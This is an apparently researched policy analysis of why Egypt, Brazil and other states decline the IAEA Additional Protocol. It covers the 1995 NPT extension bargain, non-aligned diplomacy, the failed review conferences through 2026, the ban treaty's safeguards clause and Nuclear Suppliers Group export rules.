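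Fahmy says Egypt wanted the nuclear powers to do much more on disarmament, but its immediate concerns were regional. In 1995 the delegation had instructions to push as hard as it could on disarmament without letting the conference fail over it. However, it was instructed to vote against making the treaty permanent.

He was speaking 22 years later and had an interest in making Egypt's diplomacy look consistent. But *President Mubarak's Visit and the Middle East Nuclear Debate* (1995), a Washington Institute analysis written just before the conference, supports him on the main point. By late 1994 Egypt had announced that it would not support a permanent treaty unless Israel signed.

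### How Egypt won the 1995 resolution

The United States needed 87 votes to make the NPT permanent and worried that Egypt would persuade the rest of the Arab League to vote against this. The American vice president and the secretaries of state and defence visited Israel and suggested that it make some statement of intent. Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, reportedly offered to discuss a zone free of weapons of mass destruction about two years after a comprehensive peace that included Iran and Iraq. Egypt wanted talks at once. Fahmy remembers Peres's team agreeing to commit to the NPT once there was peace, but he says they couldn't win support for it at home and the deal collapsed within a week.

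By the time the conference opened, Egypt expected to lose. Then the Americans decided they wanted the extension adopted without a vote, which would look like unanimous support. Any delegation could prevent this by requesting a vote. "The minute they decided to try to get consensus they gave us leverage," Fahmy says.

Egypt had drafted a resolution on the Middle East that named Israel. According to Fahmy, Madeleine Albright, then American ambassador to the UN, proposed passing the extension without a vote but holding a vote on Egypt's resolution. He replied that both must be treated alike. Albright could not support a text that named Israel, so he suggested that she submit her own. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, the three "depositary" states that formally look after the treaty, then sponsored a version that didn't name Israel. They also changed the proposed zone from one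 free of nuclear weapons to one free of all weapons of mass destruction. American officials complained to President Hosni Mubarak about his delegation, but he had already approved its instructions and told it to carry them out.

In the final resolution, the parties called on every Middle Eastern state still outside the NPT to join and to accept safeguards on all its facilities. They asked all parties, and the nuclear-weapon states in particular, to "exert their utmost efforts" towards the zone. Egypt let the extension pass without a vote, then stated for the record that it was not part of the majority in favour.

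Egypt's *Implementation of the 1995 resolution and the 2000 and 2010 outcomes* (2012) presents the resolution as part of the deal that made the treaty permanent. Egypt argues that the parties adopted three decisions and the resolution as a single package, and that the whole treaty loses credibility if any part of the package remains unfulfilled. Other governments have largely accepted that the resolution was part of the deal. At the 2000 and 2010 review conferences, all parties recognised it as an essential element of the basis for the extension.

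Fahmy's account suggests a narrower bargain. He believes that the extension would have passed anyway and that Egypt got something out of "a very bad hand". In return, Egypt agreed not to call a vote. He also acknowledges that Egypt received no legal promises, only a text with the sponsors' names on it. The resolution couldn't have dealt with the Additional Protocol, which did not exist yet. Egypt can fairly argue that the three sponsors owe it a serious effort on Israel, but the resolution does not make stricter inspections conditional on that effort.

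### The promised conference and the 2013 walkout

Egypt was angry that almost nothing happened in the next five years, and it could no longer bargain over the treaty's extension. Fahmy says he told a colleague that he would block the 2000 review conference. The parties at that conference named Israel for the first time and called on it to join the treaty. Fahmy says the United States changed its position because it wanted Egypt's help in pressing Iraq.

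In 2010 the parties agreed that the three sponsors and the UN secretary-general would convene a 2012 conference on the zone, to be attended by all Middle Eastern states. Finland agreed to host it. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place, citing conditions in the region and disagreement over the terms. Israel had not agreed to attend. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Egypt still called the postponement a breach of the conveners' obligations and noted that every country in the region except Israel had committed to attending.

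On 29 April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of a meeting in Geneva that was preparing for the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said that it could not keep attending meetings and agreeing to outcomes that nobody carried out. This was Egypt's most dramatic protest, but the other Arab delegations stayed, and Egypt remained in the treaty and returned to later meetings. Israel joined informal talks with Arab states in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014, but they could not agree on an agenda, and the 2015 conference collapsed over the proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

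Arab governments then took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where Israel and the United States have no veto. A UN conference on the zone has met almost every year since 2019. By the spring of 2026 it had held six sessions, all without Israel or the United States, and a seventh was due from 16 to 20 November (Tridwip, 2026, *Oman pushes for Middle East free of nuclear weapons*). The conference decides only by consensus, which is meant to reassure Israel that the others could not outvote it.

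Egypt also puts a resolution to the IAEA's General Conference each year asking for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East. The conference adopted it again in September 2026 (Xinhua, *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East*, 2026), with 112 votes in favour and none against, according to the Egyptian newspaper فيتو's *مؤتمر الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية يعتمد قرار مصر بشأن ضمانات استخدام المنشآت* (2026). These votes do not bind Israel. Egypt is campaigning for more inspections in the region while refusing more at home, and it says everyone should first reach the level of safeguards it accepted in 1981.

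### The same tactic in other treaties

Egypt has held back from several other arms control agreements. In 1992 it organised an Arab League refusal to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel stayed out of the NPT. Fahmy says that officials planned their positions on the two treaties together, in a memo of about 15 pages that Mubarak approved point by point. According to Mamdouh's *Egypt and the WMDFZ in the Middle East*, Egypt has also signed other agreements without ratifying them, and says that these unfinished ratifications give it leverage over Israel.

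| Agreement | Egypt | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Party since 1981 | Not a party |
| Additional Protocol | Not signed | Not signed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Not signed | Signed, not ratified |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| Nuclear test ban | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
| African nuclear-weapon-free zone | Signed, not ratified | Not eligible |

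Egypt links its restraint on one kind of weapon to Israel's restraint on another, rather than just matching Israel treaty by treaty. It has not signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though Israel has. This approach makes some strategic sense, since Egypt has no nuclear weapons to trade. It also means that an Israeli concession on chemical weapons or nuclear testing might not be enough to change Egypt's position.

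Egypt's position on the test ban is harder to defend. Its ratification is one of the nine still needed for the treaty to enter into force. In its May 2026 statement, Egypt placed the main responsibility for the delay on the nuclear-weapon states and those outside the NPT, and pointed out that states like itself had never tested a weapon. That argument has some merit on grounds of fairness, but Egypt could remove one of the nine obstacles itself by ratifying.

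### What Egypt gains by refusing

The IAEA has had reason to want more information from Egypt. In February 2005, after an investigation begun in 2004, it reported that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material, facilities and experiments, and called this "a matter of concern". Egypt cooperated and attributed the failures to "differing interpretations" of its safeguards obligations.

Accounts differ on how serious these failures were. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, an American security think tank, wrote in 2010 that the experiments related to producing plutonium and enriched uranium. The Associated Press reported that the IAEA had found no enrichment and no intent to make weapons. Even if the milder account is right, the failures weaken Egypt's claim that its comprehensive agreement is enough, because Egypt had not fully complied with that agreement. But they do not prove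 that Egypt refused the protocol to hide something, since its objection to one-sided obligations is much older than the investigation.

Krepon has a less charitable explanation for Egypt's focus on Israel, which he calls a "misdirection play", or feint. Israel's arsenal was not a new threat to Egypt, he argues, and the two countries had been at peace since 1979. The change was that Iraq, Iran and Syria had tried to acquire the means to make nuclear weapons. Egypt found it awkward to criticise other Muslim countries, so it criticised Israel more loudly instead. He notes that Egypt abstained in 2009 when the IAEA's Board voted on Iran's violations.

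This may explain when Egypt pressed its demand, but not where the demand came from. Egypt withheld ratification of the NPT from 1968 because of Israel, and in 1974 it proposed the regional zone with Iran. Krepon himself grants that Egypt has "a legitimate beef", since the 1995 resolution remains unfulfilled.

His other suspicion, that Egypt wants to keep its nuclear options open, has more evidence behind it. In 2010 an American interviewer asked Egypt's foreign minister, Ahmed Aboul Gheit, whether his country might need its own nuclear weapons. He answered, "We will not announce ourselves on that possibility now." Fahmy says in his interview that the armed forces let the foreign ministry run arms control as long as it did not compromise Egypt's "potential capacity". He was talking about arms in general and did not mention a bomb. But if the military can object to anything that limits what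 Egypt might one day do, it would resist a protocol that exposes nuclear research to closer inspection, whatever Israel did.

Refusal has also helped Egypt's standing in the region. No other Arab state has led on this issue for so long, and in 2010 Egypt chaired both the Non-Aligned Movement and the New Agenda Coalition. Signing alone would give up a position it has defended for decades. Kuwait has less at stake because it has almost no nuclear activities to declare and no ambition to balance Israel. It has had a protocol in force since 2003, though it told the 2026 conference that Israel's place outside the treaty was "an unacceptable exceptional situation", according to the United Nations transcript *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026).

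Russia has made it easier for Egypt to refuse. Its state nuclear company, Rosatom, is building four large power reactors at El Dabaa on the Mediterranean coast. Construction began in 2022, and Russia is lending most of the money and will supply the fuel. Russia does not require an Additional Protocol. The United Arab Emirates accepted a protocol and gave up enrichment to secure American nuclear cooperation, but Egypt is getting reactors without doing either. The project removed the main commercial pressure that Ramzy had complained about, though it can't be the original reason for the refusal, because Egypt and Russia agreed on it only in 2015. It also left Egypt heavily dependent on one foreign supplier, which Ramzy had said Egypt would not accept.

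Egypt has itself called for strict inspections in other countries. In May 2026 it asked for uninterrupted verification of nuclear material used in naval reactors, and warned about transfers from nuclear-weapon states to other states. Australia's submarines are the obvious target, but the same demand would be awkward for Brazil, which wants special procedures for its submarine fuel.

### Can a condition about Israel put pressure on anyone else?

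The states that press Egypt to sign cannot meet its condition that Israel join the NPT, because only Israel can decide to join. Egypt's refusal would work as leverage only if the United States wanted its signature enough to put pressure on Israel, and Israel gave way. Israel's leaders have long said that peace and an end to threats from hostile states must come before nuclear disarmament, while Egypt argues that arms control can't wait for peace.

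The events of 1995 suggest that a state can press another through a third party, but with limited effect. Egypt's opposition led three senior American officials to raise the matter in Israel, and Israel offered to start talks, but only after a regional peace that still hasn't come. Vice President Al Gore also said Washington did not believe the treaty's extension should depend on whether other countries joined.

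Egypt did better when it asked for something the Americans could provide themselves. At different times they sponsored a resolution, agreed to name Israel in a document, and promised a conference. In each case they also needed Egypt's cooperation at a particular meeting, by a particular date. The Additional Protocol has no such deadline. Egypt can refuse it every year without creating a crisis, and Washington can tolerate the refusal because Egypt already has safeguards on its declared material and has no enrichment plant. There is no sign that withholding the protocol has brought Israel any closer to the NPT.

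If Egypt instead wants to avoid signing, the condition works very well. It is popular at home and in the region, it rests on a grievance that even critics accept, and nobody expects Israel to meet it soon. Egypt could test American interest by asking for something smaller, such as US attendance at the UN conference on the zone. Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom already attend as observers, and the United States could join them without Israel's permission. Egypt has urged it to come but has never offered to sign an Additional Protocol in return.

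## Do the non-aligned states refuse as a group?

Most non-aligned states have accepted the Additional Protocol. In their joint papers, they defend each government's right to decline it but do not urge any to do so. Ten countries with nuclear facilities still have no protocol in force, and two of the most important, Brazil and Argentina, are not full members of the Non-Aligned Movement.

### What the movement asks for

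In April 2025 the movement's NPT members submitted joint papers to the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 review conference. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Safeguards* (2025) came closest to linkage, stating that nonproliferation efforts "must be parallel to simultaneous efforts aiming at nuclear disarmament". Brazil's 2008 strategy required the nuclear powers to move first, whereas under this wording a government could sign a protocol before they act and still insist that disarmament keep pace. The group did not say what its members would do if disarmament fell behind.

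The paper never names the Additional Protocol. The group urged every state to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement and treated anything beyond that as optional. It wrote that voluntary measures "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations" and that additional measures must not restrict the rights of states that have already given up nuclear weapons. It also called on exporters to stop limiting nuclear trade with any NPT party that has a comprehensive agreement. If exporters agreed, a country could decline the protocol without losing nuclear trade.

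The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties wants much more inspection of the nuclear-weapon states. It asked all five to accept "full-scope" safeguards, which would cover all their nuclear facilities instead of the few they now volunteer. Inspectors could then collect baseline figures for disarmament and check that the five were not helping others to acquire weapons or diverting any more civilian material to bombs. The group's companion paper, *Verification* (2025), also proposed a standing committee to monitor disarmament.

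The members are not entirely consistent about voluntary measures. They want the nuclear five to place surplus weapons material under international inspection, and want the monitoring of that pledge to become mandatory. But Action 16 of the 2010 Action Plan only encourages the five to make the pledge, just as Action 28 only encourages other states to sign a protocol. The members can reply that disarmament is a treaty duty and the protocol is not, but a nuclear-weapon state could still ask why only the first encouragement should become an obligation.

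The wording is probably mild because a joint paper has to suit members that have signed the protocol as well as members that refuse to. An Indonesian diplomat spoke for the whole group at a preparatory meeting in August 2024, according to a United Nations record, and Indonesia has had a protocol in force since 1999.

### What its members have done

*The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that 75 members of the Non-Aligned Movement had concluded an additional protocol by April 2012, and that most of those protocols were in force. That is more than 60 percent of the movement's roughly 120 members. Worldwide, 115 countries then had a protocol in force.

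By the end of 2024, 143 states had an additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). That figure includes the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols are much weaker. The other 137 also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines joined them in May 2025, bringing the number to 138 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a research project run by the charity Norwegian People's Aid.

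Some non-aligned governments accepted the protocol well before the Western governments that now promote it. Jordan's took effect in July 1998. Indonesia signed its protocol on 29 September 1999 and brought it into force the same day, a few months before Japan, more than four years before Germany and France, and nine years before the United States. South Africa also did both on a single day, in September 2002. Indonesia and South Africa have both pressed for disarmament since, and both have joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

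Cuba is a more surprising case. Hibbs lists it among the states that claimed to speak for developing countries in refusing more transparency until the nuclear powers disarmed and shared technology, but Cuba's protocol had been in force since June 2004. Namibia brought its protocol into force in 2012, when it produced about a tenth of the world's uranium and so had something to declare.

These governments seem to have signed out of self-interest. John Carlson, formerly Australia's head of safeguards, told Hibbs that states want assurance that their neighbours have no secret weapons programme, and want to give the same assurance themselves. Neither benefit depends on what the nuclear powers do with their arsenals. Signing is also a small burden for a country with little nuclear industry, so the adoption figures do not show how many governments would sign if they had as much to protect as Brazil.

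### Who is left

At the end of 2025, 46 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force. Another four (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan) had neither. The number is less important than the kind of state. Of the 64 non-nuclear-armed states that have nuclear facilities, 54 have a protocol in force, and these are the ten that do not:

| State | Non-Aligned Movement | Additional Protocol | 2017 ban treaty |
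|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Member | Signed 2018, not in force | Signed |
| Argentina | Not a full member | Not signed | Not signed |
| Belarus | Member | Signed 2005, not in force | Not signed |
| Brazil | Not a full member | Not signed | Signed |
| Egypt | Member | Not signed | Not signed |
| Iran | Member | Signed 2003, not in force | Not signed |
| Malaysia | Member | Signed 2005, not in force | Party |
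| Saudi Arabia | Member | Not signed | Not signed |
| Syria | Member | Not signed | Not signed |
| Venezuela | Member | Not signed | Party |

Even these ten do not share one objection. Brazil wants to protect its centrifuges and submarine. Egypt wants Israel to join the NPT, and Syrian officials have sometimes demanded the same. Saudi Arabia maintains that the treaty requires only a comprehensive agreement. Argentina has tied its decision to Brazil's, but its officials have also suggested to American counterparts that the main obstacle might be the work of preparing the expanded declaration. Hibbs notes that countries with a similarly complex fuel cycle needed five years or more to carry out the protocol, so the work is substantial.

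Iran has used the protocol as something to offer and withdraw. It applied the protocol without ratifying it from 2003 until 2006, and again from January 2016, when its nuclear deal with six world powers took effect, until February 2021. Algeria, Belarus and Malaysia have signed the protocol but not brought it into force. Their signatures suggest that they accept it in principle, but Belarus and Malaysia signed more than twenty years ago and would have brought it into force by now if they wanted to.

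The other 40 states have no nuclear facilities, and many are very small. They include Bhutan, Dominica, Tonga, Tuvalu and San Marino, a wealthy European microstate with no obvious grievance about technology. When the IAEA began approaching governments like these in 2010, it found some had no objection to the protocol but knew little about it. Others lacked the staff to write the declarations and laws. For them, training and legal help are more useful than progress on disarmament, and Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have run programmes that provide both.

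A shortage of staff does not explain all 40 cases. Lebanon, Oman, Qatar, Sudan and Yemen belong to the Arab League, and some of them may be holding back for the same reason as Egypt. But Arab governments are divided. Ten of the League's 22 members, including Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, have protocols in force.

Hibbs argued in 2012 that the IAEA and its supporters should concentrate on signing up the small states but keep trying to persuade the objectors. Diplomatic pressure could follow once only a few holdouts remained. He thought the objectors might not move until their leaders changed. Egypt, Brazil, Argentina and Syria have all changed leaders since, but none had signed by the end of 2025, so their reasons for refusing seem to have persisted under new leaders.

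### The argument over "voluntary"

The non-aligned states are more united about wording than about signing the protocol. At the 2000 review conference, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed making it a requirement, and other parties called this premature. By 2010 many more states had protocols, but enough states still objected to prevent a requirement.

A government could cite the 2010 final document in support of almost any position on the protocol. Supporters obtained the statement that a comprehensive agreement and the protocol together represent "the enhanced verification standard", and Action 28 encourages states to sign as soon as possible. Opponents obtained the statement that signing is each state's "sovereign decision", although a protocol is legally binding once in force. They also obtained Action 30, under which protocols should apply universally once nuclear weapons have been eliminated.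 Three developing countries, Chile, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, broke with the objectors at that conference.

Delegates argued over much the same sentences on 18 May 2026, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had circulated a draft that called signing the protocol a "voluntary, sovereign decision". Japan, France and Australia wanted to delete "voluntary", which France and Australia called redundant because the text already said "sovereign". Japan also wanted to call the protocol "essential" instead of "very important", and the United Kingdom wanted the text to welcome the fact that a large majority of parties had signed.

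Brazil wanted the sentence about sovereignty moved to the front of the passage. It argued that language from the IAEA's annual conference should not be carried over into the NPT, which has its own legal obligations. Argentina supported Brazil. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, wanted the same change and asked for Action 30 to be added. It said it always linked nonproliferation in the document with disarmament and peaceful uses. This linkage concerned the balance of a conference text, however, and ten of the governments Egypt spoke for had already accepted the protocol.

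Cameroon's protocol has been in force since 2016, yet its delegate asked the conference to weaken its call for other states to sign one and only encourage them to "consider" it. He or she worried that the phrase about an enhanced standard made the protocol look like a condition for nuclear cooperation. Mexico, which also has a protocol, was content with the president's wording. Governments like Cameroon's lose nothing by defending other states' freedom to choose, and they may want the same freedom when someone proposes a new duty. Their support makes it politically easier for the holdouts to refuse, but it does not make refusal a shared policy.

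Russia, a nuclear-weapon state, took the holdouts' side. It proposed calling the protocol "a voluntary measure" and said that states had not given the IAEA policing functions when they negotiated the NPT. It also wanted to remove a statement that comprehensive agreements alone give only limited assurance about undeclared material. Saudi Arabia and Egypt objected to the statement too, because it implied that their own agreements were inadequate. But the statement accurately described what inspectors can conclude under such agreements. Iraq had one throughout the 1980s while it secretly pursued nuclear weapons.

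France was right that "voluntary" adds little to "sovereign" in law. Both sides fought over the word because of how others might use the text. An exporter that refused to supply a country without the protocol could cite a document calling it essential, and the country could cite the word "voluntary" in reply. The conference ended without adopting a document, so the wording was never settled.

### Why three conferences failed

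Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so any government can block one. The last three conferences all ended without a document, but the Additional Protocol was not the deciding issue at any of them.

| Conference | Dispute that prevented agreement | Main objector |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | United States |
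| 2022 | References to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces occupied | Russia |
| 2026 | A sentence about Iran's nuclear programme | Iran, with the United States insisting on the sentence |

A nuclear-weapon state objected to the final draft in 2015 and again in 2022, and in 2026 there were nuclear-weapon states on both sides of the dispute over Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and again in early 2026. The IAEA's Board had also found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The final draft in 2026 stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on keeping this passage. Iran refused to accept it, and complained that Viet, the conference president, had dropped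 earlier language condemning the attacks. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not ask for a decision.

*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that because the president withheld the draft, no government had to block it publicly. Nobody therefore knows for certain who else would have objected. Russia had resisted language on North Korea and Ukraine, and South Korea, Japan and several European states were unhappy when that language was removed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the failure but suggests that another dispute might have had the same result.

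The nuclear-weapon states agreed on very little in New York, but they did cooperate to weaken the disarmament section. They had five drafts in which to do it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what had gone or been softened by the last one:

- statements about the urgency of disarmament, and criticism of states that were expanding or modernising their arsenals
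- the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely
- a call for a successor to New START
- language on never using nuclear weapons first
- a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons

The second item concerned the 1995 bargain directly. The final draft called for "constructive dialogue" that might one day help arms control, instead of a commitment to negotiate. The non-nuclear states did save one passage, which supported the test ban treaty and which the United States had tried to remove.

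They also lost most of a proposed way to hold the five nuclear-weapon states to account. The draft of 21 May provided for a public session with each of these states at every review conference, where other parties could question its report on disarmament (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). A day later, the president had limited these sessions to the next five-year cycle, closed them to the public and dropped the requirement for an interactive discussion. After the main document failed, the United States proposed adopting the passage on the review process separately, but Russia and China opposed this.

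Elbahtimy writes that many supporters of the treaty had become indifferent to the final draft by then. But no non-aligned bloc announced that it would reject the text unless the disarmament commitments were restored. Brazil, Egypt and the rest of the New Agenda Coalition said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states, and that many non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility themselves. This account is favourable to them, but it fits what happened. If the United States and Iran had settled their dispute, the conference might well have adopted a document with almost no new disarmament commitments.

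Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume they could neglect disarmament and others would still keep their existing nonproliferation obligations. Her warning was blunter than any in the non-aligned group's papers, which contain no threat to abandon those obligations. The group's members continue to call for strict observance of comprehensive safeguards.

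### The ban treaty as another outlet

Governments frustrated with the nuclear powers gained another way to act in July 2017, when they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host anyone else's. The treaty came into force in January 2021. By the end of 2025 it had 74 parties and another 25 signatories, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope instead to make nuclear weapons less acceptable.

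The ban treaty's parties accept the protocol about as often as other non-nuclear-armed states do. Of the 74 parties, 53 (72 percent) have both safeguards agreements in force, compared with 75 percent of the other states. Those others include 33 countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, and all of them except Belarus have a protocol. Without these 33, the rate among non-parties falls to 65 percent, seven points below the rate among parties. Many countries in both groups are small, so that gap may mean little, but it doesn't support the idea that anger about disarmament leads its keenest advocates to refuse inspections.

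Of the ten holdouts, only Malaysia and Venezuela are parties to the ban. Algeria and Brazil have signed but not ratified it, and the other six, including Egypt, have done neither. A state can have good reasons to stay out of a treaty that its rivals will ignore, as Egypt might say of Israel. But a government that complains about nuclear weapons while declining both the protocol and the ban has avoided two limits on its own nuclear options.

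Critics have focused on Article 3, the ban treaty's safeguards clause. It requires every non-nuclear-armed party to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and gives those without one 18 months to bring it into force. Each party must also keep whatever safeguards obligations it had when the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. South Africa therefore has to keep its Additional Protocol, while Malaysia and Venezuela do not have to bring one into force.

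Carlson and other safeguards specialists object that this wasted an opportunity. The negotiators, who largely represented governments that wanted a world without nuclear weapons, could have made the protocol a condition of joining the treaty. Instead they held states that had refused the protocol to a lower standard than states that had accepted it. A ban on nuclear weapons also needs inspectors who can find undeclared material, since a small hidden stock would matter far more in a disarmed world than it does now.

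The clause's defenders can answer that it requires no less than the NPT does, and that a stricter rule might have kept Brazil from signing. The Ban Monitor credits Article 3 for the comprehensive agreements that six states have brought into force in connection with the treaty. Ten of the treaty's parties and signatories have also brought protocols into force since 2017, though some would probably have done so anyway.

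The ban treaty is stricter with countries that give up nuclear weapons than with those that never had them. Under Article 4, a former nuclear-armed state would have to accept safeguards that can give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The Ban Monitor reads this as requiring at least a comprehensive agreement and a full protocol. The treaty thus reverses the inequality that non-aligned states complain about in the NPT. The treaty also lets Brazil ratify it while still refusing the protocol.

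## How did they resist tighter export rules?

States are free not to sign the Additional Protocol, but exporters can refuse to sell nuclear technology to those that don't. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group that coordinates export rules, once planned to consider making signature a condition of all nuclear trade. In 2011 it settled for a rule covering only the most sensitive technology, with an exception that suits Brazil and Argentina. Both are members, and any member can block a rule. Developing countries outside the group have protested for decades with much less effect.

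### How the suppliers make rules

Article III of the NPT allows states to export certain specialised equipment only under safeguards, but it doesn't list that equipment. Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a list, according to a history reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). They called it the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. The group became the Zangger Committee, named after its Swiss chairman, and its 39 members still maintain the list.

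In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test exposed large gaps in export controls, and supplier states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) recount in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*.

The Suppliers Group's 48 member governments agree guidelines by consensus, and each then applies them when it licenses exports under its own law. When a company wants to sell a listed item, its government asks the buyer's government for formal assurances that the buyer will keep the item in peaceful use under safeguards, protect it from theft, and not pass sensitive items on without the exporter's consent. One set of guidelines, published in 1978, covers items designed for nuclear use. Another, published in 1992, covers items that also have ordinary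 industrial uses, such as precision machine tools.

The guidelines are not binding in international law, but they matter to buyers because the group's members include almost every country that exports reactors or enrichment equipment. Critics call the group a cartel because buyers outside it have no vote on the conditions they must meet. The suppliers answer that most members are themselves major importers and have to give the same assurances as everyone else. This is a fair reply to the charge that sellers are acting together against buyers, but an importer inside the group, such as Brazil, can veto a condition it dislikes, while an importer outside it, such as Egypt, has no veto.

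### Does Article IV give states a right to buy?

Developing countries argue that the suppliers are taking back the access to peaceful technology that Article IV promised them. In their view, a state earns that access by accepting comprehensive safeguards, and exporters have no right to add conditions later at a meeting that state could not attend.

In its 2025 paper on safeguards, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties called on every NPT party to "refrain from imposing or maintaining any restrictions or limitations" on nuclear transfers to parties with comprehensive safeguards agreements. In its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the group criticised "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" and claimed a sovereign right to a full national fuel cycle, which would include enrichment. It would prefer rules that all states negotiate and that apply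 to everyone.

Taken literally, the 2025 demand would prevent an exporter from refusing a centrifuge plant to a treaty member it suspected of wanting a bomb, such as Iraq in the 1980s.

The suppliers reply that Article IV protects nuclear energy only "in conformity with" Articles I and II, which forbid non-nuclear states to acquire nuclear weapons and forbid nuclear-weapon states to help them. In May 2026 the United Kingdom told the review conference that the treaty "does not confer a standalone right to uranium enrichment or spent fuel reprocessing", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026). Both technologies can produce material for a bomb, reprocessing by extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States has argued that the exporter should judge whether a sale fits the treaty's aims. France argued in 2004 that the Article IV right covers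 only less sensitive items, though it also suggested that the rules on those items might be too strict.

Iran answered in the same session that its rights under Article IV are unconditional. It added, correctly, that the treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment. The United Kingdom had accepted limited Iranian enrichment in the 2015 nuclear deal. IDSA's *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'* argues that this normalised an activity that suppliers had tried to deny.

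The conformity clause gives the suppliers less support than the British statement suggests. It rules out enrichment for weapons, but it doesn't stop a state in good standing from enriching uranium for fuel. Brazil, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have done so as non-nuclear members of the treaty. The suppliers have a better argument for refusing to sell, because a state's right to develop a technology doesn't require any particular country to sell it. Article IV's duty to facilitate the "fullest possible" exchange also leaves exporters some room to decide what is possible. Brazil used its right by building its own centrifuges after others had refused to sell them.

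The complaint that suppliers never negotiated their rules with developing countries is true of some rules but not of the most important one, which since 1992 has required non-nuclear buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. A committee of the 1990 review conference had recommended this requirement, and the treaty's parties endorsed it together in 1995. The parties have never endorsed the Additional Protocol as a condition of supply. In 2010 they only encouraged exporters to "consider whether a recipient State has brought into force" its safeguards obligations. The non-aligned states therefore have a stronger case against a protocol requirement than against export controls in general.

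### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

For decades the guidelines asked members only to be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Then investigators uncovered the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that didn't already have a working plant. Several other members disliked permanently dividing countries into those with plants and those without, so the suppliers began negotiating criteria for buyers to meet.

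The draft criteria required an Additional Protocol, which would have disqualified Brazil and Argentina. Because every member had to agree, the suppliers were in effect asking both countries to vote for their own exclusion. Hibbs names Brazil as the most important objector, but Argentina had the same reason to object.

South Africa also resisted the new conditions. It has large uranium deposits and at the time hoped to enrich uranium again, as it had under apartheid. It already met the protocol requirement, so it was probably more concerned about the other criteria, which gave suppliers further grounds for refusing a sale.

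In June 2011 the 46 members agreed on a compromise. A buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must have an Additional Protocol or, until it has one, belong to a regional system of nuclear accounting and control approved by the IAEA's Board. ABACC, the inspectorate that Brazil and Argentina share, is such a system. The suppliers could say that the protocol was still the standard because they accepted the regional system only as a stopgap. But they set no deadline for Brazil and Argentina to sign the protocol, so the stopgap can last indefinitely.

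The exception doesn't guarantee that Brazil can buy anything, since exporters may still refuse to sell. It is more useful to Brazil as a precedent, which its diplomats can cite whenever someone calls the protocol indispensable.

### Why suppliers dropped the wider requirement

Before negotiating the 2011 text, the suppliers had planned to consider requiring a protocol for all nuclear trade, including ordinary reactors and fuel. Hibbs reports that officials from the objecting countries warned that resentful governments would fail to carry out a protocol they had been forced to accept, and that this would damage the protocol's credibility as an inspection tool.

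Hibbs considers this argument invalid, because the IAEA can report a state to the Board for ignoring its protocol, just as it can for ignoring a comprehensive agreement. He's right about the law. The warning about resentment may still matter in practice, since inspectors depend on cooperation. But the objectors didn't have to win the argument, because they could withhold their consent.

Commercial interests probably also counted against the wider rule. It would have ended reactor and fuel sales to every holdout, including several countries that were planning nuclear power stations. Russia, for example, would have had to break the guidelines to agree to build the El Dabaa plant in Egypt.

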